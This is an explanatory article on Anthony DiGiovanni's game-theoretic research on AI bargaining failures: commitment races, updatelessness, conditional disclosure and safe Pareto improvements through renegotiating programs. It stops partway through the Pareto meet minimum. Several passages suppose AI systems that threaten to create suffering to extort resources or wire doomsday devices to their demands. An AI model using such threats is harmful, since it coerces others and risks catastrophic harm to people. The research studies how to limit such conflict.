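# Anthony DiGiovanni's research on commitment races, updatelessness and safe Pareto improvements

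## Why capable AI systems might still end in conflict

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), studies how advanced AI systems could fail to reach a bargain with one another, and what might limit the damage when they do. According to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry, CLR began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute and took its present name in March 2020. CLR describes itself as a UK charity that researches how to reduce s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering) from advanced AI. One of its two research agendas concerns malicious traits in language models. The other, which DiGiovanni works on, concerns safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes to how parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

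MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established researchers, also lists DiGiovanni as a mentor on its *Cooperative AI* page and describes them as leading conceptual research at CLR. The projects they offer to supervise through MATS include finding the concrete conditions under which agents would want to use SPIs, and working out how SPIs would function in an early institution of many people and AI assistants, which may behave less coherently than a single agent.

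An AI system can cause suffering without wanting it, as DiGiovanni points out in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, if creating suffering serves some other goal. Threats are the clearest case. Suppose one system cares about preventing suffering and a second wants the first one's resources. The second can threaten to create suffering unless the first hands them over. If the first refuses and the second has committed to following through, the suffering happens even though neither side wanted it for its own sake. A war between systems with vast resources could do similar harm as a by-product. The guide therefore lists research into AI designs less prone to destructive conflict among the more robust ways to reduce s-risks, and in a forum comment DiGiovanni calls work on s-risks from AI conflict a top priority.

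### Ex ante and ex post

One reason to doubt that capable AI systems would end in conflict is that war destroys things both sides value. Some peaceful division would have suited both better, and agents clever enough to see that ought to settle. Political scientists call this the inefficiency puzzle of war. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) builds the puzzle into its definition of costly conflict, which is an outcome to which every agent involved prefers some other outcome.

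DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes two ways of judging a strategy. A strategy is optimal ex post if it leaves the agent better off than the alternatives would have. It is optimal ex ante if it was the best choice given what the agent believed at the time. Costly conflict is by definition bad for everyone ex post, but the choices that led to it may still have been optimal ex ante.

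The game of Chicken shows how capable systems can still end up in conflict. Two sides simultaneously choose whether to Swerve (accept a modest share) or Dare (insist on a large one). The payoffs are illustrative, with the row player's listed first.

| | Other side Swerves | Other side Dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Dare** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other side Swerves. Daring has an expected payoff of 3*p*, and Swerving has 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so Daring is better whenever *p* is above 1/2. If each side puts *p* at 0.7, it expects 2.1 from Daring and 1.7 from Swerving, so both Dare and get 0.

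Neither side miscalculated, but each was wrong about the other. Even accurate beliefs would not entirely remove the danger. If both sides Dare half the time, and both know this, neither can gain by changing its behaviour, yet they still collide in one game out of four.

### Collective action and bargaining

Discussions of cooperation between AI systems often focus on a different game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. DiGiovanni classes it as a collective action problem, in which the players agree on the outcome they want and lack only a way to reach it.

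Software may offer a way to make conditional commitments credible. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other's program and then picks an action. A program that cooperates if the other program's code matches its own, and defects otherwise, can cooperate safely because a matching program will also cooperate. Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this kind of solution in 2004 as "program equilibrium". DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that advanced AI systems will be able to make such commitments credibly.

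In Chicken, "cooperate if and only if you do" doesn't help until the players agree on what counts as cooperating. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off, and an outcome is Pareto-efficient if no such change is possible. Three of the four outcomes in the table are Pareto-efficient, and the players rank them differently, so they have to agree on which of the three to treat as cooperation. This is a bargaining problem, where all sides prefer some deal to conflict but disagree about which deal. DiGiovanni describes collective action problems as posed by nature and bargaining problems as posed by other agents. Greater capability helps with problems posed by nature, but in bargaining the other side may be growing more capable too.

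In a comment, DiGiovanni notes that a player in a Prisoner's Dilemma could submit a program to insist on a biased coin flip that leaves the opponent barely better off than under mutual defection. Once players can submit such programs, the Prisoner's Dilemma also contains a bargaining problem.

### Private information

DiGiovanni names two sources of the uncertainty that can make conflict look worthwhile beforehand. One is private information. Two sides close to war could divide the prize according to each side's chance of winning instead of fighting. But each has reason to exaggerate its strength, and the other may be unable to check.

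*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies this with an example adapted from the political scientists Slantchev and Tarar. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of some territory, and if country 2 refuses, they fight. Country 1 does not know whether country 2 is strong or weak.

For example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Country 2 wins a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, so the strong type accepts any share of at least 0.6 and the weak type any share of at least 0.2. Offering 0.6 guarantees peace and leaves country 1 with 0.4. Offering 0.2 leaves country 1 with 0.8 if country 2 is weak, but leads to a war worth 0.2 to country 1 if country 2 is strong. Country 1 does better on average with the low offer if it thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below two thirds.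 It then makes that offer, and war follows if country 2 is in fact strong.

A strong country 2 could let in inspectors to prove its strength. But DiGiovanni and Clifton also suppose that country 2 has a weak point in one of two places, and that inspectors would learn where. Country 1 would not risk a sneak attack on a guess, since attacking the wrong place would hurt it more than attacking the right one would help. After an inspection, it would know which place to attack. The strong country can therefore prefer to keep its secret and fight.

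Their solution is to make disclosure conditional. Each player submits a commitment device that reads the other players' devices. The device reveals its owner's private information to another player only if that player has submitted the matching device, and it plays its part in an agreed plan only if every player has done so. If one player submits a different device, the rest share information among themselves, tell the deviator nothing, and choose the actions that minimize the deviator's payoff. In the example, country 2 opens its gates to country 1 only if country 1 has already committed to a peaceful split and to leaving the weak point alone.

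DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem, a result that describes all the payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium. Here, payoffs can be sustained if and only if they meet two conditions. They must be feasible, meaning that some joint plan, possibly a randomised one, produces them. They must also be "interim individually rational", meaning that each player, knowing its own private information but not the others', expects at least as much as it could secure while the others were punishing it. A player that deviates gets no more than this minimum, so it gains nothing by deviating.

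The theorem extends a 2013 result by Françoise Forges, which also required incentive compatibility, meaning that no player can gain by lying about its private information. In some standard models of trade, that condition rules out efficient outcomes. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop it because disclosures in their model are verifiable, so players can withhold information but can't falsify it.

They also show how programs could implement these abstract devices. Programs that simulate each other could loop forever, so each one cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, which eventually stops the recursion. This makes them slightly exploitable. A player who cheats can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of it when ε is 0.01.

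The model makes strong assumptions. The players share the same prior probabilities about one another's private information, their disclosures are verifiable, they can read and trust one another's commitments, and they have a common source of randomness. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no present human institution or AI system is transparent enough to meet these conditions, and they offer the model as an ideal standard. Showing source code does not prove that it governs an agent's behaviour, and the code may reveal information the agent wants to keep private. They suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed environment that lets out only what the devices permit. DiGiovanni has also written that they and other CLR researchers were unsure whether marginal increases in transparency would, on balance, help AI systems cooperate.

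Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem establishes only that an equilibrium exists for each efficient deal above the floor, and there may be many such deals. Two players whose devices are built for different deals will punish each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that choosing among several arguably fair plans remains a problem, which is the same bargaining problem the players started with.

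### Committing without knowing the other side's demand

The other source of uncertainty on DiGiovanni's list remains even when both sides know how strong everyone is. If fighting is destructive enough, both sides do better by dividing the prize according to strength than by going to war, but both also do better than war if one side gets almost all of the prize. Each side has a reason to settle on its demand without letting the other's demand influence it, because a side that waits to learn the other's demand can only respond to it. DiGiovanni calls the resulting pressure a commitment race. Both sides then choose under the kind of uncertainty that made Dare attractive in the table.

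DiGiovanni writes that smart agents "will likely avoid catastrophic conflict overall", but criticizes arguments that treat this as assured. Their main reason for optimism is that aggressive demands are risky, while a wider range of opponents will accept fair ones. For example, if the payoff for both Daring in the Chicken table were lowered to −10, Dare would be the better choice only if the other side Swerved with probability above 11/12. Very destructive wars should therefore tempt only agents that are very confident the other side will back down, or that do not mind the destruction much. DiGiovanni worries that AI systems could have a wide range of values and prior beliefs, and that some of them may fit that description.

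When asked why people should work on commitment races now instead of leaving them to later, more capable AI systems, DiGiovanni replied that skill at other kinds of problem does not imply skill at commitment races. Early systems might also enter these races before thinking much about them, and people could make poor decisions about commitments and lock them into those systems. These are reasons to think the problem is neglected and urgent, but DiGiovanni has a separate and much more sceptical argument about whether working on it does good overall.

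### Cluelessness about the long run

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, considers choices made on impartial altruistic grounds, that is, by weighing all of an action's consequences for everyone, across the whole cosmos. The argument has a normative, a conceptual and an empirical premise:

- To justify preferring action A to action B on these grounds, it is not enough that A looks good by some rule of thumb. One needs a reason to expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the consequences, would assign A the higher expected value.
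- If one's understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, one has no reason to expect that idealised self to favour A, to favour B, or to judge them equal. The two are then incomparable.
- Our understanding is that coarse for any pair of actions, because of what DiGiovanni calls unawareness. There are possible outcomes nobody has thought of, and others that people can describe only vaguely.

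It follows that nobody has an impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action to any other.

Two options can be incomparable without being equally good. Suppose a project's value relative to doing nothing could be anywhere from −5 to +8, depending on unknown details, and no evidence favours one way of filling in those details. If the project and doing nothing were equally good, adding a sure benefit of 0.1 to the project would make it the better option. Here it only shifts the range to between −4.9 and +8.1, so we still can't rank the two. Critics have replied that unforeseen good and bad effects should cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the good or the bad effects are larger is no reason to treat them as exactly equal.

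*The Train to Arbitraryland*, an entry in a 2026 essay competition on the argument, disputes the argument's empirical premise. It describes a train passenger who passes a series of choices, each less clear than the last. The first is whether to press a button that is certain to wipe out humanity, and most people who think extinction is bad will feel justified in not pressing it. Later choices are whether to stop a hostile superintelligence from attempting the same thing, then whether to stop a group of bioengineers, and eventually whether to try to persuade the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously. Side effects matter more at each stop. For example, survivors of a failed attack might become better at preventing the next one. If the early choices are clear, there must be a point where justified preference ends, and the critic asks why that point should come before every choice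 that real people face.

DiGiovanni's criterion is that comparison fails once the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. This explains what the boundary is but not where it lies, so the critic's question is fair. But the essay does not identify a real decision for which comparison still works, and its author concedes that the version of the argument DiGiovanni intends has not been refuted. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the competition drew 76 essays and that none significantly changed the judges' minds. This is weak evidence for the argument, since DiGiovanni was one of the three judges and Clifton, a frequent co-author, was another.

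In a comment, DiGiovanni says that people who properly account for missing considerations should regard themselves as clueless about AI-risk interventions. That category includes efforts to prevent AI conflict, DiGiovanni's own field. Their earlier guide to s-risks answered this kind of worry by suggesting that people aim at lasting states of the world that they can foreseeably steer towards or away from in the near term. The later argument undercuts that answer, because someone must still judge which lasting state is better when all the unknown effects are taken into account.

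DiGiovanni's argument about cluelessness casts doubt on the impartial case for spending money and careers on this research. It does not affect the game theory, because whether two programs can sustain a peaceful deal does not depend on whether anyone can foresee the distant effects of publishing the proof. DiGiovanni allows that other values, such as honesty or compassion, can still guide action, and that someone who sets aside the effects they are clueless about should arguably favour causes with nearer-term benefits. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported in its review of 2025 that it was studying when efforts to promote SPIs might undermine them. Such research cannot catch the ways of backfiring that nobody has thought of, which are the ones DiGiovanni's argument depends on.

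## Why updatelessness does not end commitment races

### Why moving first pays

The name "commitment races" comes from a forum post, Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), though people had discussed versions of the problem since at least 2009. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and give no weight to history, such as whether the other side created a threat out of malice. These agents give in to credible threats, because by then giving in is the better option. For the same reason, they threaten anyone who will give in. In Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, since the other can only swerve or crash.

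An agent commits "first" if it settles its choice before it learns, or works out, what the other will do, even if the other agent chose earlier in time. Information about the other side, which is normally useful, can therefore weaken an agent's bargaining position. Because an agent can gain this information just by thinking hard about the other side, each agent is under pressure to commit after very little thought.

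Kokotajlo gives an example in which two AI systems, A and B, each resolve early on to punish anyone who bullies them. B counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, meaning the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. A uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose that each can gain at most 1. B can have its full 1 as long as A takes no more than 0.5, and every further 0.1 for A reduces B's gain by 0.2. The Nash solution gives A 0.5 and B 1, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them 2/3 each. Each system therefore regards the other's demand as bullying, and they go to war, although both adopted their rules to protect themselves from unfair treatment.

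### Acting as one would have committed

Updatelessness seems to remove the need to hurry to commit, because an updateless agent follows the policy that looked best from an earlier standpoint, whatever it learns later. The usual example is counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it gives you $1,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on heads.

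Once you have seen heads, paying gains you nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100, or $450. Many agents would therefore like to commit to paying in advance, but would refuse to pay if they had missed the chance to commit. An updateless agent pays even without a prior commitment.

If an agent can always do what it would have wanted to commit to, it seems to have no reason to commit in haste. It can study the situation, learn what the other side demands, and then ask which policy would have looked best beforehand. If that policy is to stand firm, the agent won't back down even when it learns that the other side has irrevocably committed.

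One difficulty is that the agent may not have thought of every relevant possibility from its earlier standpoint. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) propose a version of updatelessness for agents that later think of new possibilities. Such an agent works out what prior probability it should have given the new possibility at the outset, then follows the policy that would have been best under that corrected prior.

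Their example is a game of Chicken in which Alice faces a predictor who moves first, foresees Alice's policy perfectly and responds in its own best interest. If Alice will Dare whatever the predictor does, the predictor Swerves, and with the payoffs used earlier Alice gets 3. But some predictors are stubborn and Dare whatever Alice does, a possibility that first occurs to Alice when she sees the predictor Dare. A closed-minded Alice sticks to her plan and crashes, while an open-minded Alice asks what probability *q* she should have given to stubborn predictors. A policy of always Daring would have been worth 3(1 − *q*), and a policy of Swerving when the predictor Dares would have been worth 1, so she Swerves if *q* is above 2/3.

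An ordinary predictor can exploit this by Daring so that Alice thinks of stubborn predictors. Macé and colleagues accept this, because an Alice who had been fully aware from the start would have chosen the same policy. Kokotajlo objected in the comments that agents would then race to do unexpected things to shape one another's priors, which is another commitment race. The reply was that this leaves agents no worse off than full awareness would. That defends Alice's choice well, but it doesn't answer Kokotajlo's objection, since fully aware agents can race too.

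### Two updateless agents

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni first grants two large assumptions: that an agent can act updatelessly when a critical decision arrives, and that other agents can tell that it will. Open-minded updatelessness may then let an agent abandon commitments it made only because it had overlooked something. For example, if two systems would fight only because neither had thought of an impartial solution acceptable to both, they could switch to that solution once they thought of it.

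An agent that lowers its demand when it learns what the other side demands gives the other side a reason to ask for more, so the policy that looks best beforehand may be to disregard that knowledge. If both agents follow this policy, neither adjusts its demand, even if each knows exactly what the other wants. They are back in simultaneous Chicken, and updatelessness does not make their priors about each other accurate or alike. DiGiovanni credits the decision theorist Abram Demski with a similar point.

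Martín Soto argued in 2024 that updatelessness leaves most bargaining problems unsolved, and he portrayed updateless agents as afraid to learn. In reply, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised the question of whether an updateless agent has to disregard the other's demand. He said that updateless agents never need to stay ignorant, because they react to news in whatever way their past selves would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that the real choice is whether to let one's actions depend on what one learns.

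That choice has the same structure as the original game. Replacing "Swerve" in the Chicken table with "adapt to whatever the other side does" leaves the payoffs unchanged, assuming that two sides who both adapt settle on moderate shares. An adapter who meets a committed Darer gives way and gets 1, two adapters get 2 each, and two Darers get 0. An updateless agent can choose to adapt, but it has to choose from its prior, and if that prior makes it confident of meeting adapters, Daring has the higher expected payoff.

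Soto also argues that an agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, the other side can influence it; otherwise, the agent has committed in advance. The same trade-off applies to facts an agent could work out by pure thought, such as the trillionth digit of pi or an opponent's likely reasoning. An agent may therefore lock in a policy while its opinions about game theory are still crude.

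DiGiovanni also doubts the two assumptions granted at the start. Ordinary updating works well in nearly all decisions, so an agent would have to overcome a strong habit at the critical moment, though this may be easier for AI systems than for people. It would also have to work out what had been optimal from the earlier standpoint. Other agents, knowing that updating is the normal way to decide, might not believe that this one had stopped. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), DiGiovanni treats a resolution to decide updatelessly as itself a commitment. On that view, an agent that becomes updateless to avoid the race has already made a very broad commitment, and may have made it too early.

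### Insisting on a fair share

A common alternative, which DiGiovanni calls Fair Policy, is for agents to commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair demands with a probability that rises with their unfairness. Yudkowsky described a version of it in reply to Kokotajlo. Two players have $10 to divide and get nothing if they disagree, and Yudkowsky regards $5 each as fair. If the other player insists on $6, Yudkowsky agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. Demanding $6 therefore earns the other player slightly less than $5 on average, however early they make the demand. Yudkowsky concluded that commitment races occur only between agents that in some sense "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent who appears committed.

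This removes the incentive to be greedy only for a player who takes the policy into account. Against someone who has already committed to demanding $9, the policy leads to disagreement more than four times in nine. DiGiovanni argues that even if everyone who wants a fair deal agrees on what is fair, the Fair Policy solves the bargaining problem only under one of two assumptions.

One assumption is that virtually all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining will adopt updatelessness. In a commitment race, agents have to choose before they communicate. Each would need to reason that its own choice determines the other's, just as the output of one copy of a program determines the output of another. That requires nearly identical decision procedures. DiGiovanni points out that two agents can accept the same decision theory as an ideal and still differ in how they model the situation, which evidence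 they consider relevant, and what shortcuts they take.

Agents may not converge on one bargaining procedure, though DiGiovanni thinks it is reasonable to expect them to converge on whatever works best for many other problems. How well a bargaining procedure works depends on the opponent, so agents that faced different opponents in earlier, lower-stakes encounters may learn different lessons. They may also have to bargain over something important long before they are as capable as they will ever be.

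The other possible assumption is that the counterpart will treat your policy as fixed and choose its best response. But it may refuse to do so for the same reason you refuse to treat its policy as fixed, which is to avoid being exploited. Suppose the other player in Yudkowsky's example sincerely thinks that it deserves $6. It can agree to your demand for $5 with a probability slightly below 4/5, so that you would do better to accept the $4 it thinks you deserve. Each player is then trying to make the other concede, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which of them should.

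DiGiovanni argued that agents who follow causal decision theory, which counts only what an act causes, need not lose out to agents who follow logical decision theory. Logical agents choose as if they were setting the output of every reasoner relevantly like themselves. According to DiGiovanni, a causal agent could commit in advance to whatever behaviour benefits it. A commenter called interstice replied that causal agents would then commit to acting like logical ones, and the bargaining problems would not come up.

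DiGiovanni answered that such commitments benefit an agent when others observe them and respond. A commitment to a fair demand doesn't have this benefit if the other side chooses its own demand without seeing it. An agent that uses logical decision theory may also face a counterpart that doesn't use it, or that doesn't reason similarly enough for their choices to be linked. Even if their choices are linked, an agent that can break the link has a reason to do so if it is confident that the other side will concede.

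Interstice's second argument doesn't need such a link. An agent might read its opponent's source code and see that the opponent will refuse a high demand, or it might have evidence that most agents accept only roughly fair demands. DiGiovanni agreed that both possibilities matter. But an agent that commits to a high demand can hope that its opponent will read its code and give way, and insisting on a fair share is also risky if some opponents won't back down. The argument gives a reason to expect conflict to be uncommon, as DiGiovanni also does, but it doesn't show that every pair of capable agents will avoid conflict.

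### Softer ways to disagree

Agents with different ideas of fairness could at least lose less when they disagree. Yudkowsky, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes a descending series of offers. Suppose each side gets 8 if they fail to agree. You think a fair deal gives both sides 12, while the other side thinks it gives you 11 and them 13. You each start from your own fair deal and work down a list of alternatives. Each step is less fair to you by your own standard, and also worse for the other side, than the one before.

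The two lists might meet at 10 for you and 11 for them, which you both prefer to 8. They would have got 12 by accepting your idea of fairness, and you would have got 11 by accepting theirs, so neither has profited from holding out. Stuart Armstrong suggested in the comments that each side should instead get exactly what the other thinks it deserves, here 11 for you and 12 for them. This is better for both, but another commenter warned that it removes any penalty for being unreasonable. The next section explains the guarantee that renegotiation offers, which resembles Yudkowsky's proposal.

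DiGiovanni accepts that the descending series avoids conflict without rewarding greed once both sides have agreed to use it. But one side may not agree. For example, an aligned AI called Friendly might face a misaligned one called Clippy, which doesn't mind conflict much and is very confident that Friendly will back down if they bargain without the procedure. Clippy also worries that if it agrees to the procedure, Friendly will feel safe from the worst outcome and demand more. If Clippy puts the chance of Friendly backing down at 0.9 and counts conflict as 0, it might expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 from demanding 80 per cent outright and only 45 from a procedure in which Friendly holds out for half, so it opts out.

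DiGiovanni suspects Clippy is overconfident but says this needs a separate argument. Friendly could try to reassure Clippy by promising to demand no more than it would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out, a condition now called participation independence. To make the promise credible, Friendly would have to show how it would have behaved with different beliefs, which is harder to verify than an ordinary commitment.

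Another idea is to make commitments revocable. In an example from the 2026 agenda, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource, and neither can immediately check whether the other has done so. Both may do it and discover too late that their demands total 120 per cent. To avoid this, each could demand 60 per cent unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. But DiGiovanni notes that an opponent who sees this exception can exploit it by making a high demand and waiting for the retreat, which gives each side a reason to leave the exception out. The strength of that reason again depends on how likely each side thinks the other is to hold firm.

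*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) initially gave a simpler answer, that an agent can resist influence by committing before it simulates the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the scheme might stop a slight overlap between demands from escalating into disaster. This aim is more modest because it accepts that the demands may conflict.

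### Facts and standards of rationality

Much of this dispute is about whether AI systems' priors and bargaining procedures will converge before they make important commitments, how many of these systems will give way to a firm opponent, and whether they can verify one another's policies. Observation could in principle settle these questions, but nobody has yet observed the systems that matter. Soto put the chance below 50 per cent that most superintelligences will converge on the same, high degree of updatelessness and easily avoid commitment races. One of his reasons was that bargaining gets harder as the opponent becomes more capable. A stronger Go program beats humans more easily, for example, but is no more likely to beat a copy of itself.

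Selection might favour agents that adapt or agents that don't, and Soto sees arguments for each. Agents that adapt avoid ruinous fights and may survive longer, but they may also lose most of their resources to agents that don't adapt.

Other disagreements are about what counts as rational, and more data would not resolve them. Yudkowsky thinks an agent's reasoning is defective if opponents can gain by committing early against it, or if it can be drawn into a contest to commit first. DiGiovanni replies that an agent may carry out a ruinous threat because it earlier made a commitment that was a good bet given its own beliefs and goals. Macé and colleagues' dispute with Kokotajlo is also partly about rationality, because they disagree over whether an agent should mind being exploited when its better-informed past self would have accepted the risk.

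Yudkowsky predicts that sufficiently intelligent agents will avoid commitment races because he thinks that rationality requires it and that they will recognize this. The prediction loses most of its support if there is no single standard of rationality for them to recognize. Well-informed people still disagree about what it means to "win" in decision theory, and DiGiovanni takes this as evidence that agents might not converge on one standard. This is only modest evidence about minds much more capable than ours. But Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, has said that they had been thinking about commitment races since 2009 and were unsure whether a good solution exists even in theory.

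Kokotajlo is optimistic overall and expects AI systems to handle these situations better than people do, but he considers the risk high enough to make it a top priority. In an exchange with Kokotajlo, DiGiovanni concluded that people should mostly leave the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable AI systems. In his view, the urgent task for people is to make sure robust safeguards resembling SPIs are in place before those systems make incompatible demands.

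## How renegotiation limits the damage of a failed bargain

### The original proposal

A safe Pareto improvement makes the conflict that follows incompatible demands less harmful, though it does not stop the two sides from making those demands. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the idea with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament appoints a representative, who decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both representatives will raise armies. If both also demand the desert, a devastating war follows.

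The parliaments trust their representatives' judgement but can't predict it. Each parliament gives its representative new instructions to raise no army and to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war, provided the other parliament does the same. The new game has the same structure as the old one, and Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the representatives will play it the same way. A representative who would have yielded before still yields. If both would have demanded the desert with armies, both now demand it without armies, and there is no war. The parliaments can see that this is an improvement without estimating how likely each outcome is.

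DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define the idea more generally. Let *p* be the pair of programs that two players would otherwise submit, and let *U*(*p*) be the resulting payoffs. An SPI is a transformation *f* that replaces each player's program with a new one, such that

*Uᵢ*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *Uᵢ*(*p*) for every player *i* and every pair of programs *p*,

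with a strict improvement for at least one player and one pair. The improvement is "safe" because it does not depend on which programs the players would have chosen.

The SPI in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example improves on one particular default, in which the representatives play the real game. Oesterheld later pointed out that beating the default is not enough to justify an SPI, since some third set of instructions might be even better. DiGiovanni suggests that one way to solve this problem is to find a transformation that improves on any program, so that no default has a special status.

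The SPI selection problem is one of two other problems that remained. There may be many SPIs, and the players may insist on different ones. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) gives the example of two parties that could replace a war over territory with a lottery. One party might accept only a lottery whose odds match its chance of winning the war, while the other accepts only a fair coin flip.

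The other problem is explaining why an individual player would want to take part. Unlike the parliaments in the story, an agent that maximizes expected utility assigns probabilities to what the other side will do. It may think the other side is likely to back down, and worry that making conflict less harmful would weaken its own position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé try to solve both problems with programs that renegotiate.

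### Adding renegotiation to a program

DiGiovanni's agenda gives an example in which two agents, A and B, negotiate over the values of a successor AI. Each submits a program to a central server. A's program demands a 50 per cent share of the successor's values, while B's demands 80 per cent and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands are incompatible, so the device goes off.

Each agent could instead submit a renegotiation program, which keeps the original program as its default and adds a routine for dealing with failure:

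1. The program checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it runs its default.
2. If both renegotiate, it works out what would happen if the two defaults played each other. Here, B would trigger the device.
3. It looks up this outcome in its renegotiation function, a rule that assigns each outcome a replacement at least as good for both sides. If the two programs' rules give the same replacement, both programs carry it out. Otherwise, they do what their defaults would have done.

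A and B might both propose that each attempts a takeover without doomsday devices. They would still demand 50 and 80 per cent and end up in conflict, but the conflict would be less destructive.

Adding the same renegotiation function to both players' programs is always an SPI (Proposition 1 of the paper). This follows from the construction, because the programs either leave an outcome alone or replace it with one at least as good for both players.

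Proposition 2 addresses whether players would choose to renegotiate, using the concept of subjective equilibrium. In a subjective equilibrium, each player's program maximizes its expected payoff given that player's beliefs about the other's program. Those beliefs may be wrong, so a collision in Chicken can be a subjective equilibrium. According to the proposition, if some player's program in a subjective equilibrium does not renegotiate, adding renegotiation to it produces another subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs. All players will therefore renegotiate if they prefer to do so whenever it does not lower their expected payoff.

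The proof compares the old and new programs against every opponent the player considers possible. If the opponent doesn't renegotiate, or proposes a different replacement, both programs lead to the same outcome. If it proposes the same replacement, the player does at least as well with the new program as with the old one.

The claim that nothing changes in the first two cases depends on a no-punishment assumption. Each player must be certain that, whenever two programs fail to renegotiate with each other, the opponent's program responds to a renegotiation program exactly as it would to that program's default. If B instead demanded 95 per cent from any program containing a renegotiation routine, A might do better without the routine. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider this implausible, because B would be responding differently to two programs that behave identically towards it.

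### Finding a replacement both sides accept

The paper's main example is the Scheduling Game. Two people ask their AI assistants to schedule a meeting, which takes place only if the assistants choose the same slot. Player 1 prefers slot 1 and player 2 prefers slot 2.

| What the assistants choose | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
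| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

Suppose each player thinks the other will probably submit a program that insists on its own favourite slot but gives way to an opponent that never gives way. The best reply is a program that never gives way. If both players reason like this, one assistant insists on slot 1, the other insists on slot 2, and both players get 0.

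Renegotiation helps if both programs replace this outcome with slot 3, which gives each player 1. But player 1's program might propose slot 1 as the replacement, while player 2's proposes a coin flip between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each. Either proposal would give both players more than 0, but the proposals don't match, so the players still get 0. They now face an SPI selection problem, which is the same bargaining problem applied to the choice of replacement.

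The players are more likely to find a match if each program announces a set of acceptable replacements. The programs then apply a selection function, a rule that picks a Pareto-efficient outcome from the overlap between the sets. For example, suppose each player accepts any outcome that gives the other a payoff of at most 1. The best outcome in the overlap then gives each player 1. If player 2 is more generous and also accepts slot 1, player 1 gets 3. Player 1 therefore does better against a tough opponent and can still get its best outcome against a soft one.

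The players also need to use the same selection function. DiGiovanni and colleagues conclude that players have no reason to bargain over which one, much as they have no reason to care which programming language they write in. They show that any outcome the players can reach under one function is also available under another if the players announce different sets. For instance, a player facing an unfavourable function can announce a narrower set.

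Announcing sets of acceptable outcomes does not by itself guarantee a decent result, because a player's set may be very demanding. Suppose player 1 accepts only outcomes that give player 2 at most 0.5. If player 2 accepts only outcomes that give player 1 at most 1, they settle on payoffs of (1, 0.5). Adding (1, 1) to player 1's set would help player 2 without hurting player 1. But if player 2 would accept anything, player 1 can get 1.5 from a 50% chance of meeting in slot 1, which gives player 2 the permitted 0.5. Adding (1, 1) might then hurt player 1, because the selection function could pick it instead.

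Player 1 therefore wants to add (1, 1) to its set against only some opponents. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each player's set depend on the other player's program, and call this conditional set-valued renegotiation.

### The Pareto meet minimum

What a player should add depends on the Pareto meet minimum (PMM), the least each player could get in any Pareto-efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each player's lowest payoff among these is 1, so the PMM is (1, 1). Slot 3 happens to have the same payoffs.

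A player's Pareto meet projection starts from the outcome it would otherwise have reached with a particular opponent. It contains every outcome that meets two conditions:

- The opponent gets exactly what it would have got anyway, or its PMM payoff if that is higher.
- The player itself gets at least what it would have got anyway, and at least its own PMM payoff.

If the players would otherwise get payoffs of (0, 0), player 1's projection runs from (1, 1) to (3, 1) and player 2's runs from (1, 1) to (1, 3), so the two projections meet at (1, 1). If the players would otherwise get (1.5, 0.5), player 1's projection gives player 2 exactly 1 and player 1 at least 1.5. Player 1 can therefore raise player 2's payoff to the minimum of 1 without risking any of its own payoff.

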